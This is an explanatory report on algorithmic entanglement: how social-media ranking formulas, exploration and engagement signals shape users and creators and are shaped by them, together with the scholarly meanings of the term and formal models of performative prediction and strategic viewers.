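# Algorithmic entanglement: how users and ranking algorithms shape each other on social platforms

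## How a ranked feed decides who is seen

Algorithmic entanglement is the relation in which people who use a social platform adapt to the software that ranks what they see, and the software adapts to what they do. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie named it in 2014. It happens through the feed, the stream of posts or videos that a platform such as TikTok, X (formerly Twitter), Instagram or Facebook selects and orders for each person.

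Users of these platforms are viewers or creators, and many are both. Viewers scroll, watch, like and skip. Creators make the posts and depend on the feed for visibility, meaning how many people, and which ones, see a post or an account. A recommender system is the software that chooses and ranks items for each person, mostly by predicting reactions from past behaviour. It works from signals, which are recorded viewer behaviours such as likes, comments, skips and seconds of watching. Platforms use the sum of these reactions, called engagement, as a stand-in for what people value.

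### From candidate posts to a score

Narayanan (2023) argued in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that the ways platforms build their feeds are far more alike than different.

A platform holds far more posts than a model could score while someone waits, so the system first runs a fast, rather crude search that cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X (2026) lists two sources of candidates in the description that accompanies its ranking code: recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and posts from strangers that resemble what the viewer has reacted to. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and anything the viewer has already seen.

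For each post that remains, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the viewer is to like, reply to or share it, block its author, and so on. The model extrapolates from how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts, without any theory of why they reacted that way. Individual predictions are unreliable (Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok), but across millions of viewers they are accurate enough to rank posts.

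The system then combines the predictions into one number per post:

Score = sum, over all kinds of reaction, of (weight of the reaction × predicted probability of the reaction)

The probabilities come from the model. The weights come from people at the company, who decide how much a reply should count against a like. Take a platform with invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a finished video, and two posts competing for the same viewer:

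| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of finishing the video | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 1.94 |

With the reply weight at 10, post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.70 and post B scores 0.04 + 0.60 + 1.00 = 1.64, so A ranks first. If the company raises the reply weight to 15, A scores 1.75 and B scores 1.94, so B ranks first. B overtakes A once the weight passes 11.2, even though neither creator has changed anything and the viewer is as likely to take each action as before.

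X's ranking formula multiplies the predicted chance that a viewer will take each action by a weight for that action. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights that include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The formula does not count past reports, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

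Sorting posts by score gives the feed its initial order. Most platforms then adjust that order, for example by lowering the score of the fourth post in a row from one author, and insert advertisements.

In the last step, the platform logs what the viewer does with each post and uses the log in two ways. The viewer's recent actions become inputs the next time the system builds that person's feed, which can happen within minutes. More slowly, engineers retrain the model on everyone's logs, so one person's behaviour also very slightly shifts the predictions for similar people. This creates a feedback loop, because the system's output shapes the behaviour it is later trained on. Before using the log, the system has to separate the viewer's taste from the effect of a post's position. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a like for the first post is weaker evidence of taste than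 a like for the tenth.

### Exploration

A platform has no data on reactions to posts it never showed. A model trained only on the results of its own past choices would keep choosing the kinds of post it already had data about, and unknown creators would have trouble getting started. Platforms therefore reserve some places in the feed for exploration, where they show items whose appeal is hard to predict and collect data on how people react.

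TikTok (2023) says that its main feed includes some videos that match none of a viewer's known interests, partly to find out what appeals to a wider audience. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code that X released in August 2026, describes a narrower rule. X's system can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, provided the post has had fewer than 1,000 views.

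Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, who compared the feeds of five platforms for the Knight Institute, point out that exploration sometimes displaces posts the viewer would have liked more at that moment. Even feeds with a lot of novelty consist mostly of familiar material.

### A limited number of places

A post's visibility depends on how its score compares with the scores of other posts. In the worked example, the heavier reply weight raised post A's score from 1.70 to 1.75, but A still lost the top place. X's model scores each post without regard to the other candidates, so posts compete only when the system sorts them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that for one request the system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. Most viewers will not get through even those. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it, which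 came from accounts they had chosen to follow.

Every post that moves up pushes others down, so a creator can lose viewers without having done anything differently. The company may have changed a ranking weight, a competitor may have improved, or the audience's habits may have changed. To the creator, each of these looks like the same drop in views.

A small change in a post's ranking can have almost no effect on its reach, or a very large one. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network by resharing and lowered the probability that a user would see it. A 10% reduction made almost no difference, but a 20% reduction cut the post's reach about tenfold because the chain of reshares died out near its source. These numbers are specific to the simulation, but such thresholds help explain why reach is so uneven. On TikTok, according to a 2022 study that Narayanan cites, the top fifth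 of an account's videos get 76% of its views, and the most popular video has on average 64 times the views of the median one.

### When the feed ignores whom you follow

On older social networks, creators could face less of this competition by gaining followers. Candidate posts came mainly from accounts the viewer followed, though reshares spread some posts beyond a creator's followers, so a large following more or less guaranteed a minimum audience.

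A short-video feed such as TikTok's "For You" page depends little on whom the viewer follows. TikTok states that neither an account's follower count nor its earlier hits are direct factors in recommendation, though accounts with many followers still tend to get more views. Each video starts more or less from scratch in reaching an audience, which gives unknown creators a chance and makes established ones less secure. One exception is "heating", in which staff boost chosen videos until they reach a set number of views, according to leaked TikTok documents cited by Edelson, Haugen and McCoy.

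Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that TikTok begins by inferring a new user's interests from implicit signals, such as how long they watch particular videos, while other services begin with the friends or accounts the user chooses. TikTok shows one video at a time until the viewer swipes, so it can measure how many seconds they watch each one and learn from that even if they never like or comment. When someone scrolls through a page of text posts without reacting, their interest in each post is much harder to infer. TikTok counts finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest. Narayanan roughly estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on the app for four years and skips half of the videos leaves records on more than half a million videos.

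X is in between. Roughly half of the candidate posts for its main feed come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and the system multiplies those posts' scores by 0.75.

### What people click and what they value

Engagement data show what people did, which may not match what they want. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The pantry never runs out of milk, but it also restocks Doritos, which the owner cannot resist and had limited by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry switches to large bags, then orders more of them as they disappear. It predicts correctly what the owner will eat, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The manufacturer's greed does not explain this result, because the example assumes that it profits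 only if customers are happy in the long run.

They call this an inversion problem. The goal concerns a state of mind, such as a preference, but the data contain only behaviour, and inferring the state of mind from behaviour requires some understanding of how people come to act as they do. More data of the same kind will improve the predictions but won't close this gap. The same paper adds that a company that wants only engagement has no inversion problem, and that a click is only sometimes poor evidence of a preference, because quick, automatic reactions often serve people well.

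Platforms know that people don't always value what they watch. YouTube combines its prediction of how long someone will watch a video with an estimate of how much they will value it. Direct evidence of value is scarce, though. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their recommendation system on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings because they had far more completed views.

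Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook's News Feed in which white American users saw their Black friends ranked systematically lower than their white friends, and Black users saw the reverse. A similar audit in India found that Hindu users saw posts by Muslim friends much lower down. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to the system learning from quick reactions, in which people favour their own group more than they would on reflection. The friends ranked lower are seen less because of a habit that the viewer may not know about, or may even regret.

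More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for the gap on X. The study surveyed 715 users about their personal values and compared each user's "For You" feed with their "Following" feed, which holds only posts from accounts they follow. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to get extra exposure in "For You". Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), attributes this to people engaging more with what they disagree with. That seems too broad, because the study found the meaningful mismatch in replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. The two accounts are compatible, since a rare reaction with a heavy weight can still move a ranking, as with post B above, but the evidence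 does not show that people mostly like and repost what offends them.

### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is the extra visibility that ranking gives a post compared with a stated baseline. The definition needs a baseline because every feed puts posts in some order, so a post's position is higher or lower only in comparison with another order.

Studies usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed, and had the users rate them all. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger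 than the chronological ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side.

A time-ordered feed also favours some accounts, since those that post most often are seen more and, Narayanan adds, those that are already popular keep their advantage. Milli and colleagues note that comparing an engagement ranking with a time-ordered feed cannot show whether the ranking exploits a reflex or gives users the angrier posts they want from the accounts they follow but have no button to ask for. So they built a further baseline from the tweets that each user said they wanted to see. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking had picked, and the feed based on their stated preferences was less angry and less partisan. It may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's own views, which is not obviously an improvement.

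The choice of baseline can determine whether a post counts as amplified. A feed of followed accounts contains no posts from strangers, so measured against that feed, any view of a stranger's post counts as amplification. On TikTok, where strangers make most of what people watch, nearly every view would count.

Milli and colleagues compared two feeds at one moment, holding the viewer's habits and the model's training fixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks. Over that period, people can change their behavior and a ranked feed can adapt to them, so a difference at the end includes both changes.

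### The two halves of the loop

Showing that users and a ranking algorithm are entangled takes two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that people respond to the algorithm. A study has to show that viewers watch or like differently, or that creators post differently, because of the ranking and not because of changes in their tastes or the news. The second is evidence that the algorithm responds to people, which means measuring whether a change in what someone watches or likes alters what the feed offers afterwards, how much, and how soon. Either response can happen without the other. A creator may rebuild every video around a ranking rule that does not exist, and a feed may keep adjusting for months to habits that the viewer never meant as instructions.

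## Gillespie's idea of entanglement and the meanings it has taken since

Gillespie named this relation in *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), a chapter that covers far more than social feeds. He groups search engines, Amazon's recommendations, Twitter's trending topics and Facebook's News Feed together because each selects what is most relevant to a person or a public. He names six aspects of these systems that matter politically, and the fifth is "entanglement with practice."

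Gillespie chose the word "entanglement" as an alternative to "effect". Someone who studies the effect of an algorithm treats the algorithm as the cause and the user as the thing that changes. He objects that an algorithm cannot do anything until people fit it into their lives. People also produce the material it sorts. So he asks researchers to look for a "recursive loop between the calculations of the algorithm and the 'calculations' of people".

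His main example is Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Flickr's search software can return only photographs that people have posted to the archive, so its results depend on what photographers chose to shoot. Many of them post to be seen, and some are looking for work, so they have reason to find out what brings a photograph up in a search. They may start choosing subjects and compositions that fit the site's categories, and their new photographs then join the archive.

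This account is plausible, but Gillespie writes only that the algorithm "may induce" such shifts, and he gives no measurements. He also points out that the archive had other reasons to change, as Flickr grew, competed with Facebook, introduced tiered pricing and was bought by Yahoo.

### How people turn towards an algorithm

Gillespie says the photographers are making themselves "algorithmically recognizable". Companies that sell search engine optimization do this professionally, but he regards them as only the most visible example of a much more common practice. Twitter users do it when they add a hashtag. Teenagers did it when they tagged Facebook updates with unrelated brand names, hoping Facebook would show the updates to more of their friends. People also use the same knowledge to hide. Users of Napster, an early file-sharing service, misspelled singers' names ("Britny Speers") so that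 other users could find the songs but the record companies' software could not.

Gillespie doubts that all of this counts as cheating. A press officer who times an announcement for the evening news is also adapting to the medium that might carry it.

Some people are better at adapting to ranking algorithms than others because they know more about how the algorithms work. Most users guess, sometimes badly. Some, for example, retweeted the same message repeatedly, hoping to make it trend. Spammers and optimizers have no better official access, but they infer the criteria by running tests. Advertisers and business partners see a little of the system, the partners under non-disclosure agreements. When Gillespie was writing, legislators had received only the most general explanations. X has since published ranking code, which narrows the knowledge gap mainly for people who can read it.

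Gillespie also describes adaptation that has little to do with visibility. The media scholar Roger Silverstone used "domestication" for the way people absorb a new technology into their routines and give it meanings that its makers never planned. In Gillespie's examples, people search for their own names to reassure themselves that they exist publicly, and others feed false data to systems that track them. Facebook users keep posting even as they protest changes to the feed.

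A deeper change would be for people to adopt an algorithm's idea of what is worth knowing, which Gillespie calls its "knowledge logic". Google's ranking rests largely on the assumption that a page matters if other well-regarded pages link to it, and someone who uses Google every day may come to share that assumption without noticing. Gillespie cites the media scholar Taina Bucher, who argued that Facebook's early ranking formula taught users to see a comment on a friend's photo as a gesture that counts. He concedes that such shifts are "easy to theorize, but substantially more difficult to document".

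On this account, users help shape algorithms, but the companies control the logic, maintenance and redesign. They can replace the ranking overnight without changing how the screen looks, and users then have to work out what happened.

Nearly all of this concerns how people respond to algorithms. Gillespie discusses how algorithms respond to people mostly in an earlier part of the chapter, on how companies try to anticipate their users. There he remarks that every click and query changes the tool a little, and he describes engineers who show different rankings to different groups and keep the version that users prefer. The two-way relation described in the previous section therefore combines two parts of Gillespie's account. The algorithm's part in that relation has grown since he wrote, because such adjustments are now mostly automatic.

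### An older and stronger meaning

Scholars of organisations were already using the word in a stronger sense. Orlikowski (2007), in *Sociomaterial Practices*, argued that people and material things stand in "constitutive entanglement", meaning that they become what they are through their relation, rather than starting out separate and then influencing each other.

One of Orlikowski's examples is a Google search. The result depends on code that engineers maintain, links that millions of people have put on their own web pages, and the words the searcher types. She sees no point in asking how much of the result is human and how much is technical. Another example is an investment firm that gave its staff BlackBerrys, early phones that delivered email around the clock. A senior associate said few colleagues went longer than seven or eight minutes without checking. They all came to expect quick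 replies from one another, and she thinks it is misleading to describe them as simply "using" a device.

Introna and Hayes (2011), in *On sociomaterial imbrications*, applied this idea to an algorithm. They studied teaching and assessment in Greek public universities to understand what happens when Greek students encounter plagiarism-detection software in Britain. They also use the term "constitutive entanglement", meaning that we make algorithms and algorithms also make us. They found that the software made some students out to be plagiarists when they were not, and cleared others who were.

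Plagiarism-detection software looks for long runs of identical characters. According to *Addressing the Inherent Biases in Automated Systems*, Lancaster University's summary of this research, a student who copies a passage and changes every fourth word will escape detection, while a student with weaker English who stitches together longer fragments, often without intending to cheat, will be caught. Introna's later article *Algorithms, Governance and Governmentality* describes how students adapted to Turnitin, the best-known of these programs. Some paid the company $7.95 a paper to check their work before they handed it in, and some came to think of good writing as writing that the software does not flag.

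These students do what Gillespie's photographers do, but with the opposite aim. It is harder to find evidence that the software changes in response to them. Turnitin's database held 337 million student papers, but Introna reports no change in the matching rule in response to students' rewriting. He would not see that as a gap, because he thinks the program is a plagiarism detector only as long as tutors and students treat its score as evidence. They therefore help make it one whether or not its code changes.

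Gillespie's chapter cites neither Orlikowski nor Introna and Hayes, so their work is a precedent for his use of "entanglement" but not clearly its source. His use also conflicts with Orlikowski's. Gillespie treats users and algorithms as separate parties that adjust to each other over time. Orlikowski rejects the idea that people and technology are "mutually shaping" each other because, she says, it assumes that they were independent beforehand. By her definition, a feed and its viewers adapting to one another would not count as entanglement. Gillespie's version drops her claim that people and technology do not exist independently, but it adds users who want visibility and a company that owns the algorithm and can rewrite it.

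Treating users and algorithms as separable is useful for anyone who wants to test or improve a feed. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma (2012), in *Sociomateriality as a Lens for Design*, objected that if social and material things are inseparable, a designer cannot take a system apart and rearrange it. They preferred the term "imbrication", which describes things that overlap like roof tiles, depending on each other to form the roof but keeping their own shape. Experimenters must also assume that a person and a feed are separable in order to switch someone from a ranked feed to a chronological one and compare the results.

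The stronger meaning is still current in research on how people use computers. Baumer et al. propose that "human" and "algorithm" are categories that come into being only together. Elsewhere the word's meaning has become very loose. Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, a review for anthropologists, counts cables, data centres, waste disposal and intellectual property rights among the "infrastructural entanglements" of algorithms. These affect how a platform runs, but a word that covers them all is of little use for describing whether a creator's habits and a feed's ranking change together.

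### How openly people ask for what they see

Lewandowsky, Robertson and DiResta (2023), in *Challenges in Understanding Human-Algorithm Entanglement During Online Information Consumption*, place the coupling between a person and an algorithm on a continuum from implicit to explicit demand. Demand is explicit when people say what they want and implicit when the system infers it from what they do. In a review of their article, *The Need to Look Deeper and Investigate Big Tech Algorithms*, Eastwood gives subscribing to a YouTube channel as an example of explicit demand and TikTok's "For You" page as an example of implicit demand.

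Three familiar cases show how the scale works:

| | What the person asks for | What the system still decides | What the system can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | A topic, in words | Which results appear, and in what order | The results the person opens |
| Followed account | One source, once | Which of its posts appear, and how high | The follow, and reactions to the posts |
| Autoplaying video feed | Nothing beyond opening the app | Every video | Seconds watched, skips, likes |

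A search query belongs near the explicit end because the person has named the subject. It isn't a pure request, since two people who type the same words can get different results.

Following an account is an explicit request at first, but becomes less explicit over time. A chronological feed shows the account's posts as they are published, while a ranked feed uses the follow as one of many signals for choosing posts. Someone who followed a cookery channel three years ago may now see few of its recipes and many by strangers, without having asked for either change.

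An autoplaying feed sits at the implicit end. Unlike in the other two cases, viewers cannot avoid giving feedback, because they have to watch a video for a few seconds to find out what it is about. But they also give explicit feedback by liking videos and following accounts, so the scale describes single acts better than whole platforms.

A position on the scale also doesn't show how much the user or the algorithm is changing. Someone who follows 300 accounts on a chronological feed has made 300 explicit demands, but no ranking has adapted to them. A newcomer to an autoplaying feed has made no explicit demands, and the system hardly adapts in the first few minutes.

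Earlier recommendations can also produce explicit demand. A feed shows a viewer a stranger's post, the viewer follows the stranger, and from then on the stranger's posts look like something the viewer requested. Lewandowsky and his co-authors mean this sort of thing when they say that the loop can have long-term effects by modifying the underlying social network. This makes it harder to assign blame. Of the 23 YouTube studies they reviewed, 14 implicated the recommender system in leading people to problematic content, and only two argued that it was not involved. Yet some of those viewers will have subscribed to extremist channels themselves, and a count of videos watched cannot show whether a recommendation led them to subscribe.

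*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) gives "entanglement" another meaning, a user's inability to connect what they do on a platform with what the platform then shows them and how it makes them feel. This failure of understanding can occur with or without mutual shaping. A creator who understands the ranking correctly and profits from it is entangled in Gillespie's sense but not in this newer one, which would instead cover a viewer baffled by a feed that doesn't respond to anything they do. From here on, this report uses "entanglement" to mean mutual shaping. That also differs from what Bucher calls the "algorithmic imaginary", people's ideas of what algorithms are and do, which may be wrong and still guide behaviour.

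### Does "each shapes the other" exclude anything?

*Technohybridism* (2026) lists several cases of mutual shaping that sociologists and philosophers have described outside social media. Ian Hacking observed that when experts classify people, the people change, and the classification then has to change with them. Financial models can shape the markets they describe. Gillespie's press officer and the evening news are another example. If the claim is only that users and algorithms influence each other, it is almost certainly true.

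Gillespie's categories make the problem worse because they cover almost anything a user could do, short of leaving the platform. A creator who copies what the ranking algorithm rewards is becoming algorithmically recognizable, one who feeds it false signals is resisting, and one who complains about it but carries on as before has domesticated it.

The phrase rules out a feed that changes its users without being changed by them, and one that merely mirrors tastes they already had. But even a faint response in each direction would rule these out, and a faint response would hardly matter. Suppose a platform starts showing someone 10 extra cooking videos a week, and their reactions lead the system to add another 5, then another 2.5, and so on. The increase settles at 20. If each round adds only a tenth of the previous one, the increase settles at about 11, and ignoring the loop makes little difference.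 In general, an initial change *d* grows to *d* / (1 − *g*), where *g* is the fraction that each round passes on to the next, so long as *g* stays constant and below 1. A researcher who reports only that both responses exist has shown that *g* is above zero, but not how large it is.

Once someone states which behaviour should move which ranking, and by roughly how much, the claim can fail. These observations would count against it:

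- People who learn how the ranking works go on behaving exactly like people who have not learned. This is a fair test only for those who stand to gain, mainly creators, and who didn't already know. It would also leave open slower changes that need no knowledge, such as a taste that grows with exposure.
- People change what they do and the ranking stays where it was. Reddit suits this test, because readers' votes and comments move an article up or down the page. The field experiment in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* encouraged readers to fact-check articles in order to influence how the algorithm ranked them.
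- Creators make the same changes at the same time on a service whose ranking did not change, or which does not rank at all. Fashion or the news would then be the better explanation.
- Both sides respond, but to different things. If creators rewrite their captions for a system that attends only to watch time, each half of the loop could pass a test of its own while no loop existed.
- A platform stops its system from learning from a randomly chosen group of users, and months later those users see, watch and post much the same things as everyone else. This would be the most direct evidence that the loop adds nothing, and only a platform could collect it.

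Lewandowsky and his co-authors complain about that dependence. Researchers lack access to the relevant platform data, and much of what they do know came from whistleblowers. Lewandowsky and his co-authors support a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require companies to open user data to approved researchers. Many claims about entanglement remain untested because of this shortage of data, though they are still testable.

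Gillespie's own wording supports a reply to the charge that his idea of entanglement is loose. He calls the chapter a "conceptual map" and its six aspects "lines of inquiry", and he says that the list is provisional. Read this way, entanglement is advice about where to look, and it should be judged by whether people who follow it notice things that others miss. Sometimes they do. For example, someone who expects a feedback loop between users and algorithms has a reason to prefer the seven-week experiment on X to a comparison of feeds at a single moment.

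The reply works, but if entanglement is a guide to research, it cannot also be a result of research. A study of whether creators add hashtags because they believe the ranking rewards them can support or refute only that claim, not the idea of entanglement. The reply also doesn't protect Gillespie's statement in the chapter that an algorithm will fail if users do not fit it into their practices, because that is a prediction. If people resented a feed and worked around it but kept opening it for years, he would at least have to say what he means by failure.

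## Formal models of users, creators and a feed that learns from them

A formal model of mutual shaping has to specify who responds to what, and how strongly. Most researchers let one party adapt, whether users, creators or the feed, and hold the others fixed. This keeps the mathematics solvable, but on a real platform all three adapt, so it matters which ones a model holds fixed.

### Retraining on behaviour the system has influenced

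A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce performative predictions, which change the outcome they predict. They count recommendations as performative because recommendations shape preferences and therefore consumption.

Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, whatever model is running. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a map, D(θ), from a model's settings θ to the data that people produce once that model is in use. Retraining then becomes a repeated step:

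next θ = the settings with the least error on the data D(current θ)

In this framework, retraining can reach settings that fit the data they produce, so retraining again changes nothing. The paper calls this a stable point. Engineers, by contrast, often treat retraining as an endless effort to keep up with changing data.

In an invented example, a topic that fills a share *x* of someone's feed makes up a share 0.2 + 0.5*x* of what that person watches. The 0.2 is the interest they would show unprompted, and the rest comes from seeing the topic in the feed. At each retraining, the platform sets *x* to the latest watching share. Starting from 0.2, the share rises to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and settles at 0.4, twice the unprompted interest. Starting from 0.9, it falls to 0.4 as well. The formula for this settling point is the same as for the cooking videos earlier, *d* / (1 − *g*), with *d* = 0.2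 and *g* = 0.5.

With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. Retraining still converges, but the share ends at 1, a feed with nothing else in it. If the platform explores by always keeping a tenth of the feed for other topics, the share settles at about 0.64 instead of 1.

At a stable point, the model correctly predicts that the topic will take 40% of the person's watching, but the platform can't tell from its logs that the unprompted figure is 20%. It could find out by deliberately cutting the topic to 20% of the feed, which ordinary retraining never does. Watching would fall only to 30%, and the two observations together would give the line relating the topic's share of the feed to its share of watching.

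Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one clear bottom) and if a small change in the model produces only a limited change in people's behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For feeds, the doubtful condition is the limit on people's response. The invented feed meets it, because a change in the topic's share changes watching by only 0.5 or 0.8 times as much. A feed might not meet it if a topic takes off suddenly once enough people have seen it.

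The paper uses a coin to show that a stable point need not be the most accurate one. Suppose the chance of heads is 60%, plus a quarter of however far the forecast lies above 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of about 63%, and the coin then comes up heads 63% of the time. A forecast of 70% would be wrong, since the coin would land heads only 65% of the time, but the average squared error would fall slightly, from 0.232 to 0.230, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If the coin stands for a viewer who either finishes a video or doesn't, a company that picked models purely by their accuracy after launch would have a slight reason to exaggerate people's tastes. The gain here is tiny, and the example is not evidence that any platform does this.

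*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a worse case, in which methods that look for stable points end up at the point with the greatest error once the model's influence on what it predicts is included. Accuracy may also be the wrong aim. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness to prevent it, and so hopes the prediction will be wrong.

The framework keeps the map D fixed, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same behaviour. It therefore cannot account for boredom, news or viewers who gradually work out what the feed is doing. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes, it also assumes that people respond smoothly, but does not model what they want. In the invented feed, for example, the person watches more of a topic because more of it appears, without making any decision.

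### Viewers who plan ahead

People who know the feed is learning from them can act on that knowledge. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines two ways of behaving. In its model, each time the platform recommends an item, the viewer responds with some behaviour (such as watching for 50 seconds and tapping "like") and gets a payoff that depends on both.

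- Under the **naive policy**, the viewer always picks the behaviour with the highest payoff right now.
- Under the **strategic policy**, the viewer picks the way of behaving with the highest expected total payoff over all the recommendations to come, given what they believe about how the algorithm chooses them.

If only one recommendation is left, the two policies coincide. Strategization is the departure from the naive policy for the sake of later recommendations.

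Suppose a viewer is shown a cat video that is worth 1 to watch. The viewer believes that watching it will bring ten more cat videos worth 0.2 each, for a total of 3, while skipping it will bring ten mixed videos worth 0.5 each, for a total of 5. A naive viewer, who considers only the current video, watches it. A strategic viewer skips it, and the system wrongly infers that this viewer dislikes cat videos. The strategic viewer's choice depends on how many future videos it affects. If it affected only the next three, watching would be worth 1.6 and skipping 1.5, but with four or more, skipping is worth more.

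The definition refers to the algorithm the viewer believes in, which may not be the real one. A viewer who thinks that only likes count will watch the cat video without liking it, and expects 6. If the system ignores a single view, the viewer who skipped the video gave up a pleasure worth 1 and gained nothing. So two people with the same tastes can leave opposite records because they have different beliefs about the algorithm. The model also gives each video a fixed payoff regardless of what came before, so the fall from 1 to 0.2 has to mean that the later cat videos are worse. It cannot represent a viewer who is tired of cats, although wanting variety is an obvious reason to skip one. Cen and colleagues suggest extending the model to give payoffs to whole sequences of videos.

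An earlier paper, *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), shows that a false record of a user's tastes can help the platform. In its example, the platform earns 1 for every click, and the viewer gains 1 from clicking on a film they like and loses 1 from clicking on one they dislike. The platform recognizes only three kinds of viewer: those who click on horror, those who click on comedy and those who click on anything. Suppose a viewer likes 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If they click on everything they like, the platform classifies them as clicking on anything and serves half of each, and they click on 45% of what they see. If they skip even the comedies they like, the platform classifies them as a horror viewer and serves 99% horror, and they click on 79%. Both sides gain because the platform has no category for someone who likes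 mostly horror and a little comedy, and the viewer's selective clicking makes up for that.

This data can mislead the platform when the platform uses it for another purpose. The records show a person who never clicks on comedy, which was true only under the old algorithm. Cen and colleagues prove that such data cannot reliably predict what would happen under a changed algorithm, such as one that ranks toxic posts lower. They also show that giving the platform a richer set of viewer types, normally an improvement, can reduce the clicks it gets when viewers are strategic. Switching to a signal that people don't consciously control, such as how fast they scroll, works only until they hear about it. The researchers recommend making strategic behavior unnecessary, for instance by offering several algorithms to choose from or better ways to give feedback.

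These models assume that viewers know the platform's algorithm perfectly and can work out where its beliefs will end up. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects most users to behave non-strategically and pick what they prefer at the moment. The disagreement is about how many users behave strategically, which experiments can address. In one experiment, people using a music player changed how they used the "like" button according to what the researchers told them about the algorithm.

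#### When skipping is a way to be recognised

The horror fan gains from acting strategically, but *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) describes viewers who lose by it, even though their platform's goal matches theirs exactly. During a trial period, the platform shows new users majority, mainstream and minority videos equally often. Majority viewers like the majority videos and most mainstream ones, while minority viewers like most mainstream and most minority videos. The platform assumes that what people watch during the trial reflects what they like, and then chooses one kind of video to show each person.

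In the resulting equilibrium, minority viewers watch no mainstream videos during the trial. This follows from the paper's numbers if one assumes, for simplicity, that these viewers like nearly every mainstream and minority video. The trial is so short that 72% of them would not happen to watch any minority videos. Any of those viewers who watched a mainstream video would look like a member of the majority. A minority viewer who watched freely would therefore have about a 20% risk of getting the wrong feed, and since the right feed is worth 2, the expected loss is about 0.41. Watching the mainstream videos is worth only 0.33, so minority viewers skip them even though they would enjoy them.

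In the paper's model, minority viewers also watch minority videos they dislike, to strengthen the signal. This part is weaker, because under the example's ranking rule, someone who avoids everything else gets minority videos anyway, so the extra watching gains nothing. Some of the TikTok users Haupt and colleagues surveyed did describe doing it, though, perhaps because they don't know the rule.

Each viewer's distortion makes sense for that viewer but hurts the rest of the group, because it makes the group look more stereotyped to the platform than it is. In this example, an unpersonalised feed of mainstream videos would do almost as well, and nobody would have to pretend. The paper proposes milder remedies. The platform could promise not to count mainstream videos as evidence, choose more informative videos for the trial, or assume that the minority is somewhat larger than the data suggest.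 A platform that anticipated the pretence would do at least as well as the naive one, but to anticipate it the platform would need to know people's real tastes, which the pretence hides.

### Viewers who act for other people

Minority tastes can also disappear from recommendations when users behave sincerely. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) considers a platform that sees only a noisy signal of each viewer's type and recommends what is most likely to suit them. If the noise affects both groups equally, minority content gets at most the minority's share of the population, because the majority is the better guess in doubtful cases. If the noise is uneven, a 10% minority could receive anything from 0% to 20% of recommendations, depending on which group's behaviour is easier to read.

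Viewers who notice such a loss sometimes try to repair it for others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) model people who deliberately engage with posts that don't interest them, so that the system will recommend those posts to people who would like them. The models of strategic viewers above cannot describe this, because in them each person's behaviour affects only their own feed.

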